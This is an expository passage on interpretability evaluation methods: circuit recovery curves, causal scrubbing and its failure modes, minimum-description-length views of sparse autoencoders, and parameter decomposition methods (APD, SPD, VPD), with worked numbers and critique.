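A comparison of two versions of GPT-2 Small shows how a target and an area can lead to opposite conclusions. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained both versions for a further billion tokens on the same web text in the same order. One received ordinary training. The other received *adversarial training*, in which half of the training loss came from text whose token vectors an algorithm had shifted slightly in the direction that raised the loss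 most. This made the second model much more robust to such shifts, which raised its loss by 0.36 nats, compared with 1.64 for the standard model. Both models still chose the right name on more than 99% of IOI prompts.

Elimadi wanted to know whether a model with simpler representations also has smaller circuits. The robust model's representations were simpler by several measures; for example, 26% fewer SAE features were active on the important words of IOI prompts. Elimadi then ranked all 32,491 edges of each model with EAP-IG and measured the recovery of circuits of increasing size:

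| Edges kept | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Robust model | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

At a target of 70%, the standard model has the smaller circuit, with 512 edges to the robust model's 1,000. At 85%, both need 1,000. At 90%, the standard model needs 4,000 edges and the robust model needs 1,000. At 95%, the standard model needs 16,000 and the robust model needs 2,000.

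The standard model has a larger area under the curve than the other model, 0.87 compared with 0.60. Elimadi computes the area on a logarithmic scale, where the maximum is about 10.4. Both areas are small because circuits with fewer than about 100 edges have negative recovery in both models, which cancels most of the larger circuits' contribution. The standard model's lead comes from circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges.

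This ranking depends on the scale and the starting point. On a linear scale, as in *MIB*, the same measurements give areas of about 0.94 for the standard model and 0.96 for the robust one. The robust model also scores higher on the logarithmic scale if the area starts at 512 edges instead of one.

Elimadi treats circuits below 85% recovery as too incomplete to count and uses the area only to describe partial recovery. By the 85% standard, the robust model has the smaller circuit. But what 85% means depends on the baseline. Elimadi's altered prompts swap the two names, and with such a baseline, 85% recovery corresponds to only about 70% of the model's logit difference.

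The edge counts are also less precise than they look. Elimadi tested 16 circuit sizes, each about twice the one before. A count of 1,000 means that the curve reached the target between 512 and 1,000 edges, so two models with the same count could actually differ by almost a factor of two. At 95%, the standard model's true count could be from 4 to 16 times the robust model's, assuming the curves rise steadily between the tested sizes.

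Recovery doesn't always rise with the number of edges. The robust model's recovery reaches 97% with 2,000 edges but falls to 92% with 4,000. If the target were the size from which recovery *stays* above 95%, the robust model would need 8,000 edges, and its advantage would shrink from eightfold to twofold. Elimadi used 200 prompts, and because the standard model's recovery barely changes between 2,000 and 8,000 edges, an error of one percentage point could halve or double the number of edges it needs to reach 90%.

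The advantage of robust models at high recovery seems to hold across training runs. Three other adversarially trained models that passed Elimadi's checks reached 95% with 2,000 edges, and so did one trained on different web text, whose standard counterpart needed 8,000. The standard model's advantage at 70% is much less certain. One of the other robust models needed the same number of edges as the standard model, and on the different web text the robust model needed only 512 edges while the standard model needed 1,000.

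All of these results come from GPT-2 Small, one search method and mainly one task. Elimadi also tested the task of continuing a range of years, but the robust model was considerably worse at it, so a smaller circuit there could reflect a weaker behaviour. EAP-IG's edges were ranked by absolute score, which probably explains why the smallest circuits had negative recovery. Ranking them by signed score might change the part of the curve where the standard model leads.

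### Choosing the part of the curve that matters

A single number is safest when the curves don't cross, as in Gao and colleagues' comparison, where the sparse model had smaller circuits at every target loss. Researchers have to measure the curves to show that they don't cross, so they may as well publish the curves too. A useful report would give the recovery at every size tested, including values below 0% and above 100%, and state the search method and the number of prompts.

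It should also say which part of the curve the question concerns. Someone who wants a rough account of a behaviour, short enough to read in an afternoon, should compare recovery among circuits of perhaps a hundred edges. Someone who wants to rule out other influences on the behaviour should look at the high end of recovery, where Elimadi's standard model needed 15,000 more edges to get from 87% to 98%.

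## Causal scrubbing

Recovery curves and completeness tests treat an explanation as a list of parts, so they can't check whether it is right about what each part does. *Causal scrubbing*, Redwood Research's method from 2022, tests both the choice of parts and the account of what they do. Suppose the explanation for a head is that it detects only whether a name has occurred before. Replacing the head's output on one prompt with its output on another should then do no harm, as long as the name has occurred before in both prompts or in neither. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe the method as randomly swapping activations that have the same meaning under the interpretation. The algorithm makes all these swaps in a single run and measures how much worse the model does.

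### A hypothesis as two graphs

To use the method, a researcher has to write the explanation in a formal way, as three objects:

- a *model graph*, which computes the behaviour of interest, usually the model's loss on an example;
- an *interpretation graph*, whose nodes compute features that a person can understand;
- a *mapping* from each node of the interpretation graph to a node of the model graph.

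Every edge in the interpretation graph must have a counterpart in the model graph. Under the hypothesis, any model node outside the mapping is irrelevant.

The mapping pairs up nodes but doesn't specify how the model encodes a feature. If node A represents whether a number is greater than 3, it could output 1 for yes and 0 for no, or the reverse, or any two vectors. The interpretation only sorts inputs into groups, and the test checks whether inputs in the same group are interchangeable at that node.

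Researchers may redraw the model graph as long as the new graph gives the same output on every input in the dataset. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* uses this freedom to test formulas for a head's output. Researchers can write the output as the formula's prediction plus an error, then claim that the error is irrelevant. If the formula is poor, the error contains something the model uses, and scrubbing it will hurt performance.

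### The algorithm on a small example

*Causal scrubbing* illustrates the procedure with inputs of three numbers and a label, such as (5, 6, 7, True). In the model, nodes A, B and C read the numbers, and D combines their outputs to predict the label. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, and D computes whether either check succeeded. Under this hypothesis, the third number and node C are irrelevant.

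Take (5, 6, 7, True) as the reference input. The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. According to the hypothesis, all that matters about D is whether either of the first two numbers is greater than 3. For the reference input the answer is yes, so the algorithm draws another input with the same answer, say (8, 0, 4, True), and aims for D's value on that.
2. D depends on A and B. In (8, 0, 4), the first number is greater than 3 and the second is not. For A, the algorithm draws an input that also has a first number greater than 3, say (9, 2, 6, True). For B, it draws one whose second number is not, say (1, 3, 5, False). For C, any input will do, say (2, 7, 1, True).
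3. A supposedly uses only the first number, so the 9 stays and the other two numbers come from a random input. A might therefore run on (9, 4, 3). In the same way, B keeps its 3 and might run on (7, 3, 8).
4. D combines the outputs of A on (9, 4, 3), B on (7, 3, 8) and C on (2, 7, 1). The algorithm then computes the loss against the reference label, True.

None of the reference input's numbers remain. If the hypothesis is right, A still outputs yes, B outputs no, and D correctly predicts True.

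Now suppose A really responds only to first numbers from 4 to 6, and C responds to those from 7 upwards. The intact model is right on every input, but the claim that C is irrelevant is false. In the run above, A receives a 9 and C receives a 2, so neither responds. D predicts False, and the loss is high.

The algorithm repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the results to get the *scrubbed loss*. It visits a node once for every path from that node to the output, so its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

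The score is the same recovery measure as before, but it uses the scrubbed loss instead of the circuit's loss, and the baseline is the loss with Redwood's shuffled labels. A hypothesis that the output is unrelated to the input scores 0%, because scrubbing under that hypothesis is equivalent to shuffling the labels.

### Balanced parentheses

Redwood first applied the method to a transformer with three layers of two heads each, which classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and its nesting depth never goes below zero.

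Redwood's broad claim is that three heads pass the results of these tests to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 report the count test, together with whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis, and head 2.1 reports the depth test. Two further claims describe where the heads get their information. One says that 1.0 and 2.0 rely on an earlier head that computes the proportion of opening parentheses. The other says that 2.1 relies on a separate yes-or-no signal about depth at each position. Here are the results, with two reference points at the bottom:

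| Claims tested | Loss | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| broad claim only | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| broad claim, and the source of the count | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| broad claim, and the source of the depth | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| all three | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| always guess a 26% chance of "balanced" | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
| shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The intact model has a loss of 0.0003. Each added claim permits more swaps, and with all three claims a single run combines activations from up to 51 inputs. Of these, 42 feed into head 2.1, which is supposed to signal a failure if the depth test fails anywhere, so one misleading activation can make the scrubbed model classify a balanced string as unbalanced. With an early version of the depth claim, the loss was 3.61 on balanced strings, compared with 0.97 overall. A claim can therefore lose many points even if it is nearly right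 at every position.

Some errors barely lower an explanation's score. An earlier version of the broad claim left out the check on the first parenthesis and scored 88%. Redwood could not tell from that score that something was missing, because most strings that pass the count test also start with an opening parenthesis. It added the check because it had studied the model by other means.

The second-to-last row is awkward for the method. In the test set, 26% of the strings are balanced, so predicting that probability for every string gives a loss of 0.573. The full hypothesis does worse, with a loss of 1.22, and so does the one about depth. On Redwood's scale, the constant guess would recover 87%.

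Redwood acknowledged that it should have reported this comparison, but still considered the 72% meaningful. The intact model is extremely confident, and scrubbing preserves that confidence, so each wrong answer adds a lot to the loss. If right answers add almost nothing, a loss of 1.22 with 18% of answers wrong is about 7 nats per error. Redwood expected that rescaling the scrubbed model's outputs would make it much better than the constant guess, but did not report trying this. The accuracy figures give some support, since the scrubbed model is right 82% of the time and the constant guess 74%. Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the study, replied that nobody else should be expected to care about scores worse than a constant's without extensive justification. That seems fair, because the constant guess gets 87% on the same measure, and few readers who see "72% recovered" would suspect this.

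### Induction heads

The second study was on a two-layer language model without MLPs. *Induction heads* help a model continue text that repeats. For example, after "Mr. Dursley" has appeared once, they help it complete "Mrs. Durs" with "ley". In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, so "ley" carries a record of "urs". When "urs" appears again, an induction head in the second layer attends to the token with that record, "ley", and copies it.

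*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* turns this into three claims. The induction heads' queries and values come directly from the tokens, and their keys come only from the head that marks the previous token. The study scrubbed each claim separately and then all three at once:

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| all first-layer heads contribute, through their average attention to the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
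| queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| four first-layer heads run without any scrubbing | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| three of these act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| the previous-token head also behaves differently after certain words and quotation marks | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The induction-head study used a different baseline from the parenthesis study. It set zero recovery at a loss of 0.213 nats, the loss when only the induction heads receive another text. The intact model's loss is 0.160, so the entire scale is 0.053 nats wide. The standard account leaves the loss at about 0.194, which gives a score of 35%. If the baseline had been 2 nats, which is still lower than the parenthesis study's 4.30, the same account would have scored 98%. The higher score for parentheses, 72%, therefore doesn't show that Redwood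 understood the parenthesis model better.

The scores in the table share a baseline, so they can be compared with each other. They show that the standard account leaves out contributions from several first-layer heads, mostly to the queries. In the test that raised the score from 35% to 62%, the heads' attention patterns came from an unrelated text, so the contributions behind that gain did not depend on attention patterns specific to the current text.

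### Vague hypotheses

The researchers preferred the 86% hypothesis to the 91% one because they wanted a more specific account of what the heads do. The 91% hypothesis scored higher because it left four heads intact. The score doesn't reflect their preference for specificity, because a hypothesis is penalised only for what it claims is irrelevant or interchangeable, and citing more of the model doesn't lower its score.

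In the extreme case, the interpretation graph has a single node for the whole model, which computes whether the string is balanced. The only permitted swap is between the model's outputs on two strings with the same label. This leaves the average loss unchanged, so the hypothesis scores 100%. A large hypothesis can also be uninformative. If every interpretation node copies its whole input, no two different inputs are equivalent, so there is nothing to swap. The induction study used interpretation nodes of this kind, so it tested claims about which connections matter but not about what any node computes.

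A hypothesis can be true but too vague to show the mechanism. Suppose a model decides whether *x* is greater than *y*, both positive, by checking whether 1/*x* is smaller than 1/*y*. A single node labelled "*x* > *y*" passes causal scrubbing, although the model never compares the two numbers directly. A node labelled "sorts the list" passes for any sorting algorithm. If the hypothesis divides the sorting into steps, swapping activations at each step can distinguish one algorithm from another. Causal scrubbing detects wrong steps in simple cases. For example, when a graph adds four digits from left to right, the hypothesis that it adds them from right to left has a much higher scrubbed loss than the correct one.

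The dataset also limits the test. *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a feature that involves a particular first name at three exact positions in a text and a last name at three others. Probably only one text on the web fits, so there is no other input to swap in. The method also requires feature values to match exactly, so it doesn't swap two inputs on which a continuous feature is nearly equal. In both cases the features are too fine-grained for swaps to test the hypothesis, so a high score is no evidence for it.

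Redwood said it preferred specific explanations, other things being equal, but had no settled way to reward them. It tentatively suggested a budget for how much a hypothesis may reduce the randomness of the swapped-in inputs. The single-node hypothesis would use much of this budget because it requires all the nodes inside the model to run on the same input.

### Errors that cancel

A specific and false hypothesis can also get a perfect score, because the method compares average losses. Suppose a model should add up a list of digits whose last entry is always +1 or −1, with equal probability. The model adds all the entries correctly but then adds 2, so its absolute error is always 2. Someone claims that it ignores the last entry. Scrubbing replaces that entry with a random one:

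| True last entry | Swapped-in entry | Error |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 4 |

The average error is still 2. The swap changes the model's output half the time, but it lowers the error as often as it raises it. In a simulation of this example with three other digits, the shuffled baseline was 6, so the false claim recovers (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%.

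An even simpler case is a model that should compute the exclusive or of two bits but outputs the first bit. It is wrong on half of the four possible inputs. The false hypothesis that it outputs the second bit lets the algorithm randomise the first, and the model is still wrong half the time, so the scrubbed loss matches the model's loss exactly. The shuffled baseline is also 0.5, so the recovery formula becomes 0/0.

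Both examples need a model that makes mistakes. If the loss is zero on every input, a swap can only raise it, so no decrease can cancel an increase. Language models always have some loss on natural text, so the problem is more relevant to them than to the nearly perfect parenthesis model.

The interpretation graph can also supply information the model lacks. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a game in which a model is asked for one bit of a code it can't work out. In easy mode, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses and averages 0.5. In hard mode, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so the model answers "I don't know" and gets 0. Its average across the two modes is 0.25.

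Someone might falsely claim that the model outputs the correct bit in hard mode. Under this hypothesis, a hard input is equivalent to any easy input on which the model guesses that bit. After scrubbing, the model answers half the hard inputs correctly and averages 5 points on them. Its average on easy inputs falls to 0.25, but its overall average rises to about 2.6, more than ten times what it can actually achieve. This excess would look suspicious on its own, but within a larger hypothesis it could offset performance lost elsewhere.

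In the parenthesis study, Redwood tested a version of the depth claim in which the information at each position came from a single swapped-in input, and it recovered 77%. A second version, which split that information into several terms, each from its own input, recovered 84% even though it made more claims. Redwood concluded that the gain was not legitimate, because mixing several inputs had diluted the misleading signals that sometimes caused the model to report a failure.

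### Stricter scores and an adversary

Comparing losses example by example would expose the first two false hypotheses. A swap raises or lowers the error by an average of 1 in the adding model and 0.5 in the exclusive-or model. Comparing the scrubbed model's output with the original output is stricter still, because a prediction that is 1 too high and one that is 1 too low have the same loss.

Redwood decided against comparing outputs because the explanation would then have to account for noise. For example, "its output has nothing to do with the right answer" is a good explanation of the average loss of a model with random weights, but explaining its output on each input would require describing those weights. Trained models also contain noise, such as when two features share a neuron and interfere with each other. Even an explanation that matches every output can omit components whose effects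 cancel.

Which score to use depends on the purpose. The average is enough for someone who wants to know why a model does well on a test set. An auditor looking for rare failures needs to compare individual examples, because the average can hide those failures, but must accept that some of the mismatch is noise.

Redwood itself proposed letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis. The algorithm then makes only the swaps that both the original hypothesis and the added detail allow. If the score changes considerably, the original hypothesis left out something that matters. In the guessing game, the adversary can add that the model distinguishes easy from hard mode. The algorithm then swaps hard inputs only with other hard inputs, and the average falls from 2.6 to the true 0.25. In the parenthesis study, the adversary could require that the terms at each position come from the same input,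 which would bring the 84% back down to 77%.

This adversary can't catch the adding model. Random swaps within a group turn +1 into −1 as often as the reverse, so the average error stays at 2 however the adversary groups the inputs. A stronger adversary could choose the swaps itself and always swap in +1, which would make the error 2 on half the inputs and 4 on the other half, for an average of 3. To catch the exclusive-or model, it would have to choose the worst swap for each input separately, which would make the model wrong every time.

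The more freedom the adversary has, the less the score reflects how wrong a hypothesis is. A correct hypothesis would survive, because none of its permitted swaps affects the output. But a hypothesis that is wrong about one input in a thousand could score as badly as one that is wrong about all of them, since the adversary would use that one input wherever the hypothesis allowed it. The adversary may also want to redraw the model graph in a way that doesn't fit the original hypothesis, and Redwood didn't know how to combine the two. *Causal scrubbing* adds in an appendix that a check that rejects every false explanation is probably NP-hard.

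### What the authors made of the scores

A few months after *Causal scrubbing* was published, co-author Buck Shlegeris wrote in a comment on it that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," he wrote. The scores were low enough to rule out that the explanations were basically correct, but he could not tell whether a partly correct explanation was good enough for safety work or too incomplete to be useful. He suggested using the score to search for explanations, then judging those explanations by what people could do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

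In a later review, Shlegeris was more positive about the metric, calling it by far the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation accounts for. He was also more negative about the field, and thought that other researchers had not adopted the metric partly because it was tedious to implement and partly because it made their explanations look bad. He thought the explanations were in fact bad, and as far as he knew, nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. The results helped convince Redwood to stop working on interpretability, and Shlegeris was glad it did.

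Another commenter replied that people had used the method on small models with decent success, and that a published explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well. This supports Shlegeris's reading because it suggests that the method gives good scores to good explanations. The induction result also supports it, since the standard account left out several heads and adding them raised the score.

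Still, the scores don't precisely measure how poor the explanations are. A low score means that at least one of the claims is false, because true claims permit only harmless swaps. How low the score is depends on the baseline and on how many claims the test combines. In a separate discussion, one of the method's authors said he regretted presenting it as a test of hypotheses. He preferred to say that causal scrubbing computes a strong prediction of the hypothesis, which one can then compare with the truth. The prediction is that making all the permitted swaps together leaves the average loss unchanged.

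### Uses in 2025 and 2026

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists two popular ways to check that a circuit causes a behaviour, causal scrubbing and the *interchange intervention*. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the output unchanged, while the interchange intervention also includes swaps that should change the output and checks that it changes as the hypothesis predicts. In the small example, giving A a first number of 2 when the second number is also small should turn the prediction from True to False.

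Recent papers seem to borrow parts of the method more often than they run the whole algorithm. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation. Gao and colleagues adopted its requirement that an explanation account for the strength of an activation. For example, someone who says that a feature means "inside a string" should either explain why its strength varies or claim that the variation doesn't matter. Gao and colleagues tested whether this variation matters in their weight-sparse transformers by replacing each node's activation with one of two fixed values, depending on whether it was above or below a threshold, and measuring the loss on the task.

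*The Key Handoff* (2026) uses scrubbing to choose between rival hypotheses about how three *hybrid* language models, which combine attention with other kinds of layers, look up an item in their context. The experiment transplants an internal state from one prompt into another and records how the logits of seven candidate answers change. It then repeats the transplant with states from prompts that share only the lookup key with the original donor, only the answer, or only the row. In all three models, the states that shared the key best preserved the pattern of changes. This design avoids two of the difficulties with Redwood's score. It compares outputs instead of average losses, and because all three hypotheses are tested the same way, nobody has to decide what a good absolute score would be.

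*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses sampling error. Researchers typically run a few thousand swaps and report one number, often after watching the results come in and looking for failures. Ordinary confidence intervals are not valid if researchers can stop whenever the result looks good, so Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often they check. The method also lets researchers concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. It weights each result to correct for how much more often its swap was chosen, so the score still estimates an average over the original mix of swaps rather than a worst case.

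Sampling error was probably minor in the parenthesis study, where the standard error of the 1.22 loss was 0.07, or less than two points of recovery. Asiaee also shows that a score is specific to the mix of swaps used. A hypothesis can do well when each internal variable is swapped with a probability of 10% and badly when the probability is 50%, which is a much harsher test. Causal scrubbing always makes every swap that the hypothesis permits, which is one reason its scores are lower than those of gentler tests.

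## Description length

Causal scrubbing penalises an explanation for false claims but gives it no credit for being short. The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle measures size and error in the same unit, bits. Suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver what a model outputs on a set of prompts. The sender could transmit an explanation of the model, followed by whatever corrections the receiver needs to get the outputs exactly right. Information theorists call this a *two-part code*. Its length is

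total = bits to state the explanation + bits to correct its errors,

and the best explanation is the one with the smallest total. Citing the whole model makes the first term large, and citing nothing makes the second term large.

If the receiver uses the explanation to predict the model's outputs, the average size of the correction per output equals the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and the explanation's. One nat is 1.44 bits, so a circuit with a divergence of 0.1 nats needs about 14,400 bits of corrections over 100,000 prompts.

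### The cost of naming a circuit

Suppose the receiver has a list of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small's graph, and the sender wants to pick out *k* of the *N* edges. The two could number all the possible selections in advance, so that the sender only has to transmit one number. This takes

log<sub>2</sub>(*N* choose *k*) = log<sub>2</sub>(*N*! / (*k*! (*N* − *k*)!)) bits.

For large graphs, this is close to *N* × *H*(*k*/*N*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability *p*. With 1,000 edges, *H* is 0.198 and the exact description length is about 6,400 bits, or 6.4 bits per edge. Conmy and colleagues' 68 edges would take about 700 bits, or 10 per edge.

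When both terms are in bits, one can calculate how many extra edges a gain in fidelity justifies. Suppose a circuit of 68 edges has a divergence of 0.10 nats from the model and a circuit of 1,000 edges has a divergence of 0.01 nats. The larger circuit takes 5,700 more bits to name but needs 0.13 fewer bits per prompt for corrections, so its total is smaller for more than about 44,000 prompts. The number of prompts matters because the sender states the explanation once but has to correct its errors on every prompt.

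However, this calculation only covers the names of the edges. Naming all 32,491 edges takes zero bits, because there is only one way to select them all, so if only names counted, the whole model would be the shortest explanation. The sender also has to say what the edges compute. Good compression reduces English to roughly one bit per letter, so a 60-letter sentence about each of 1,000 edges would add 60,000 bits. In the example above, this would raise the break-even point from 44,000 prompts to about 475,000. Transmitting the weights would take far more bits. A single attention head in GPT-2 Small has about 197,000 weights, or 1.6 million bits at 8 bits per weight.

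### Sparse autoencoders as codes

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies MDL to SAEs. A sender transmits which features are active and how strongly, and a receiver uses the SAE's dictionary to rebuild the model's activation.

Researchers usually want an SAE to reconstruct activations accurately with few active features, a count called *L*<sub>0</sub>. If *L*<sub>0</sub> is the only measure of simplicity, wider dictionaries nearly always look better, because one specialised feature can replace a combination of general ones. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention an SAE that learned dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one feature for every activation in the dataset. *L*<sub>0</sub> is then 1 and the reconstruction is perfect, but the dictionary is a copy of the data.

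Counting bits adds a cost for width, because picking a feature out of a larger dictionary takes a longer index. If the dictionary has *D* features and each active feature's strength takes *B* bits, an activation costs at most about

*L*<sub>0</sub> × (*B* + log<sub>2</sub> *D*) bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues use this formula to compare a published SAE for one layer of GPT-2 with two extremes, taking *B* as 7:

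| Code | Numbers sent | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| published SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| the raw activation | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257<sup>128</sup> | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row because it multiplies 7 by 1,999, where the formula adds them. The SAE code is still the shortest, but by much less than the paper reports. The comparison also favours the SAE because its reconstruction loses 7% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes lose nothing.

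Their experiment on MNIST's handwritten digits is more careful. They trained SAEs of different widths on the images and compared only those with the same reconstruction error. They then rounded the feature strengths as coarsely as they could without noticeably changing the error, which left about 5 bits per active feature. They calculated the entropy of each feature's rounded strengths across the images and summed these entropies. The sum is the average number of bits per image for a code that gives common values shorter messages.

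SAEs with narrow dictionaries needed many active features per image, so most of the bits specified how strongly each feature was active. Their features were small fragments of digits, or patterns spread over the whole image. SAEs with very wide dictionaries used few features per image but needed many bits to specify which ones. Their features looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. Dictionaries of intermediate width gave the shortest code, with features that resembled pen strokes and could appear in several digits.

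This is a good result for MDL, because strokes are probably what a person would choose as the parts of a digit. But Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the features by looking at them, and MNIST is a much simpler case than a language model. They did not run this comparison on GPT-2, where their evidence is the calculation in the table.

### When to split a feature

MDL can also help decide whether a combination of two features deserves a feature of its own. Suppose features A and B are each present in 10% of activations. One SAE has a feature for A and a feature for B. Another has three features: A without B, B without A, and both together. The two reconstruct the activations equally well. Here are the average numbers of active features and bits, ignoring the features' strengths:

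| How often A and B occur together | Active features, two-feature SAE | Active features, three-feature SAE | Bits, two-feature SAE | Bits, three-feature SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% (strongly related) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Using three features is sparser in both rows, but it gives a shorter description only when A and B often occur together. This fits the intuition that a combination needs its own name only if it is common.

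The bit counts in the table assume that the sender encodes every feature separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that using relations between features can shorten the code. For example, every bird is an animal, so the sender can first say whether "animal" is active and mention "bird" only if it is. If 10% of activations involve an animal and half of those involve a bird, this takes 0.569 bits on average, compared with 0.573 for separate "bird" and "other animal" features. The hierarchy saves little here, and it scores worse on sparsity because a bird activates two features instead of one.

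### Who pays for the dictionary

A two-part code should also count the bits needed to send the dictionary, but Ayonrinde and colleagues leave them out of their calculations. In the blog version of *Interpretability as Compression*, they explain that the sender transmits the dictionary only once, so the bits it adds per activation become negligible with enough data.

That is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed size. At 7 bits per number, the GPT-2 dictionary of 25,000 features takes about 134 million bits. Spread over a billion tokens, that is 0.13 bits per token, tiny compared with 1,405.

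It fails for a dictionary that grows with the dataset. If each of a billion activations has its own feature, picking one takes a 30-bit index. If the dictionary's bits aren't counted, this lookup table gives a far shorter description than the SAE. The problem doesn't show in the table above because the lookup table there has a feature for every *possible* text of 128 tokens, and almost none of those texts would occur in a real dataset. If the dictionary's bits are counted, the lookup table takes at least 5,376 bits per activation, because each entry is a full activation that the receiver uses once.

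Even then, a lookup table can be shorter than the SAE description on a small dataset. With 10,000 activations, the table takes about 5,400 bits per activation, while the SAE takes 1,405 bits plus 13,400 for each activation's share of the dictionary. The SAE description becomes shorter only above about 34,000 activations, or some 260 texts of 128 tokens. Many circuit studies use a few hundred prompts, so memorising the prompts could give a shorter description than explaining the behaviour.

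*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) counts every part of the description, including the bits for the dictionary, divided by the number of tokens it serves, and the bits needed to correct the reconstruction to a chosen accuracy. The study compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose features come in small blocks that switch on together. On activations from DINOv3, a vision model, the block versions gave shorter descriptions at every dictionary width and level of sparsity tested. The best blocks had two to four dimensions, which suggests that some of what this model represents needs more than one dimension.

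### Splitting up the weights

An SAE describes a model's activations, which are the results of its computations. *Parameter decomposition* instead describes the weights used in those computations. It tries to write the weights as a sum of components so that only a few simple ones are needed for each input.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They want the components to meet three conditions:

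- They add up to the original weights.
- As few as possible are needed to reproduce the model's output on any one input.
- Each is simple, which they measure by *rank*. A rank-one matrix reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction to its output. A matrix of rank *r* is a sum of *r* such matrices.

The last two conditions come from a formula for what they call *mechanistic description length*. If there are *C* components, describing which ones the model used on an input takes

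sum over the active components of (log<sub>2</sub> *C* + *α* × rank) bits.

The first term identifies a component, and *α* is the number of bits needed to state how strongly each of its rank-one parts contributed.

The choice of *α* determines how finely the method divides the model. Merging two rank-one components saves one index whenever the model uses both, but it wastes *α* bits whenever the model uses only one. Merging shortens the description if

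(how often both are active) × log<sub>2</sub> *C* > (how often exactly one is active) × *α*.

With 1,024 components, an index takes 10 bits. If *α* is also 10, two components should merge if they are active together more often than separately. If *α* is 100, they have to be active together ten times as often as separately. If *α* is 0, everything merges into a single component, which is the original model. The formula therefore can't determine how many mechanisms a model has until someone chooses *α*.

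Rank and the number of active components are hard to optimise directly, so APD uses approximations. It estimates each component's influence from gradients, keeps a preset number of the most influential ones and trains them to reproduce the model's output.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy models whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One model compresses 40 input features into 10 channels and then recovers them, using a separate column of its weight matrix for each feature. APD's components pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the columns (cosine similarity 0.996) but were about 6% shorter. Another model computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, so each neuron contributes to several functions. APD found a component for each function, although some components also contained part of another function.

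### From toy models to a language model

APD uses a lot of memory because each component is as large as the entire model. It is also sensitive to the preset number of active components, and nobody would know the right number for a real model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addresses both problems. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one *subcomponents*, which take up much less memory. Since the subcomponents all have the same rank, minimising the description length mostly means minimising how many are active.

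SPD replaces the preset number with small networks trained to predict how necessary each subcomponent is for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, and trains the altered model to give the same output as the original. A penalty keeps the importance values low. A subcomponent with an importance of 0 should therefore be safe to remove, wholly or partly, alongside any other unimportant ones.

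SPD recovered the columns in the squeezing model with almost no error in direction and got their lengths right to within about 1%. It also worked on a version with an extra matrix in the middle, where APD failed. In the 50-neuron model, both methods found 100 separate mechanisms in the matrix that feeds the neurons, but they disagreed about the matrix that reads from the neurons. APD split it into about 100 parts, while SPD treated it as one mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because of a poor choice for the number of active components. They had not been sure which answer to expect before SPD, so a plausible but mistaken decomposition was possible even in a toy model with supposedly known mechanisms.

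*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a small language model. Its method, VPD, developed at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes two main changes to SPD. It tests the decomposition against deliberately harmful ablations as well as random ones, and it adds a penalty for subcomponents that are often active.

The penalty addresses a weakness of rank as a measure of simplicity. A rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated mechanisms that the model uses on different inputs, and splitting it wouldn't reduce the number of active subcomponents on any input. Bushnaq and colleagues motivate the penalty by counting bits. A rounding error in a subcomponent affects the output each time the model uses that subcomponent, so subcomponents used more often have to be stored more precisely. If the damage grows with the square of the rounding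 error, a subcomponent used four times as often needs one more bit per number.

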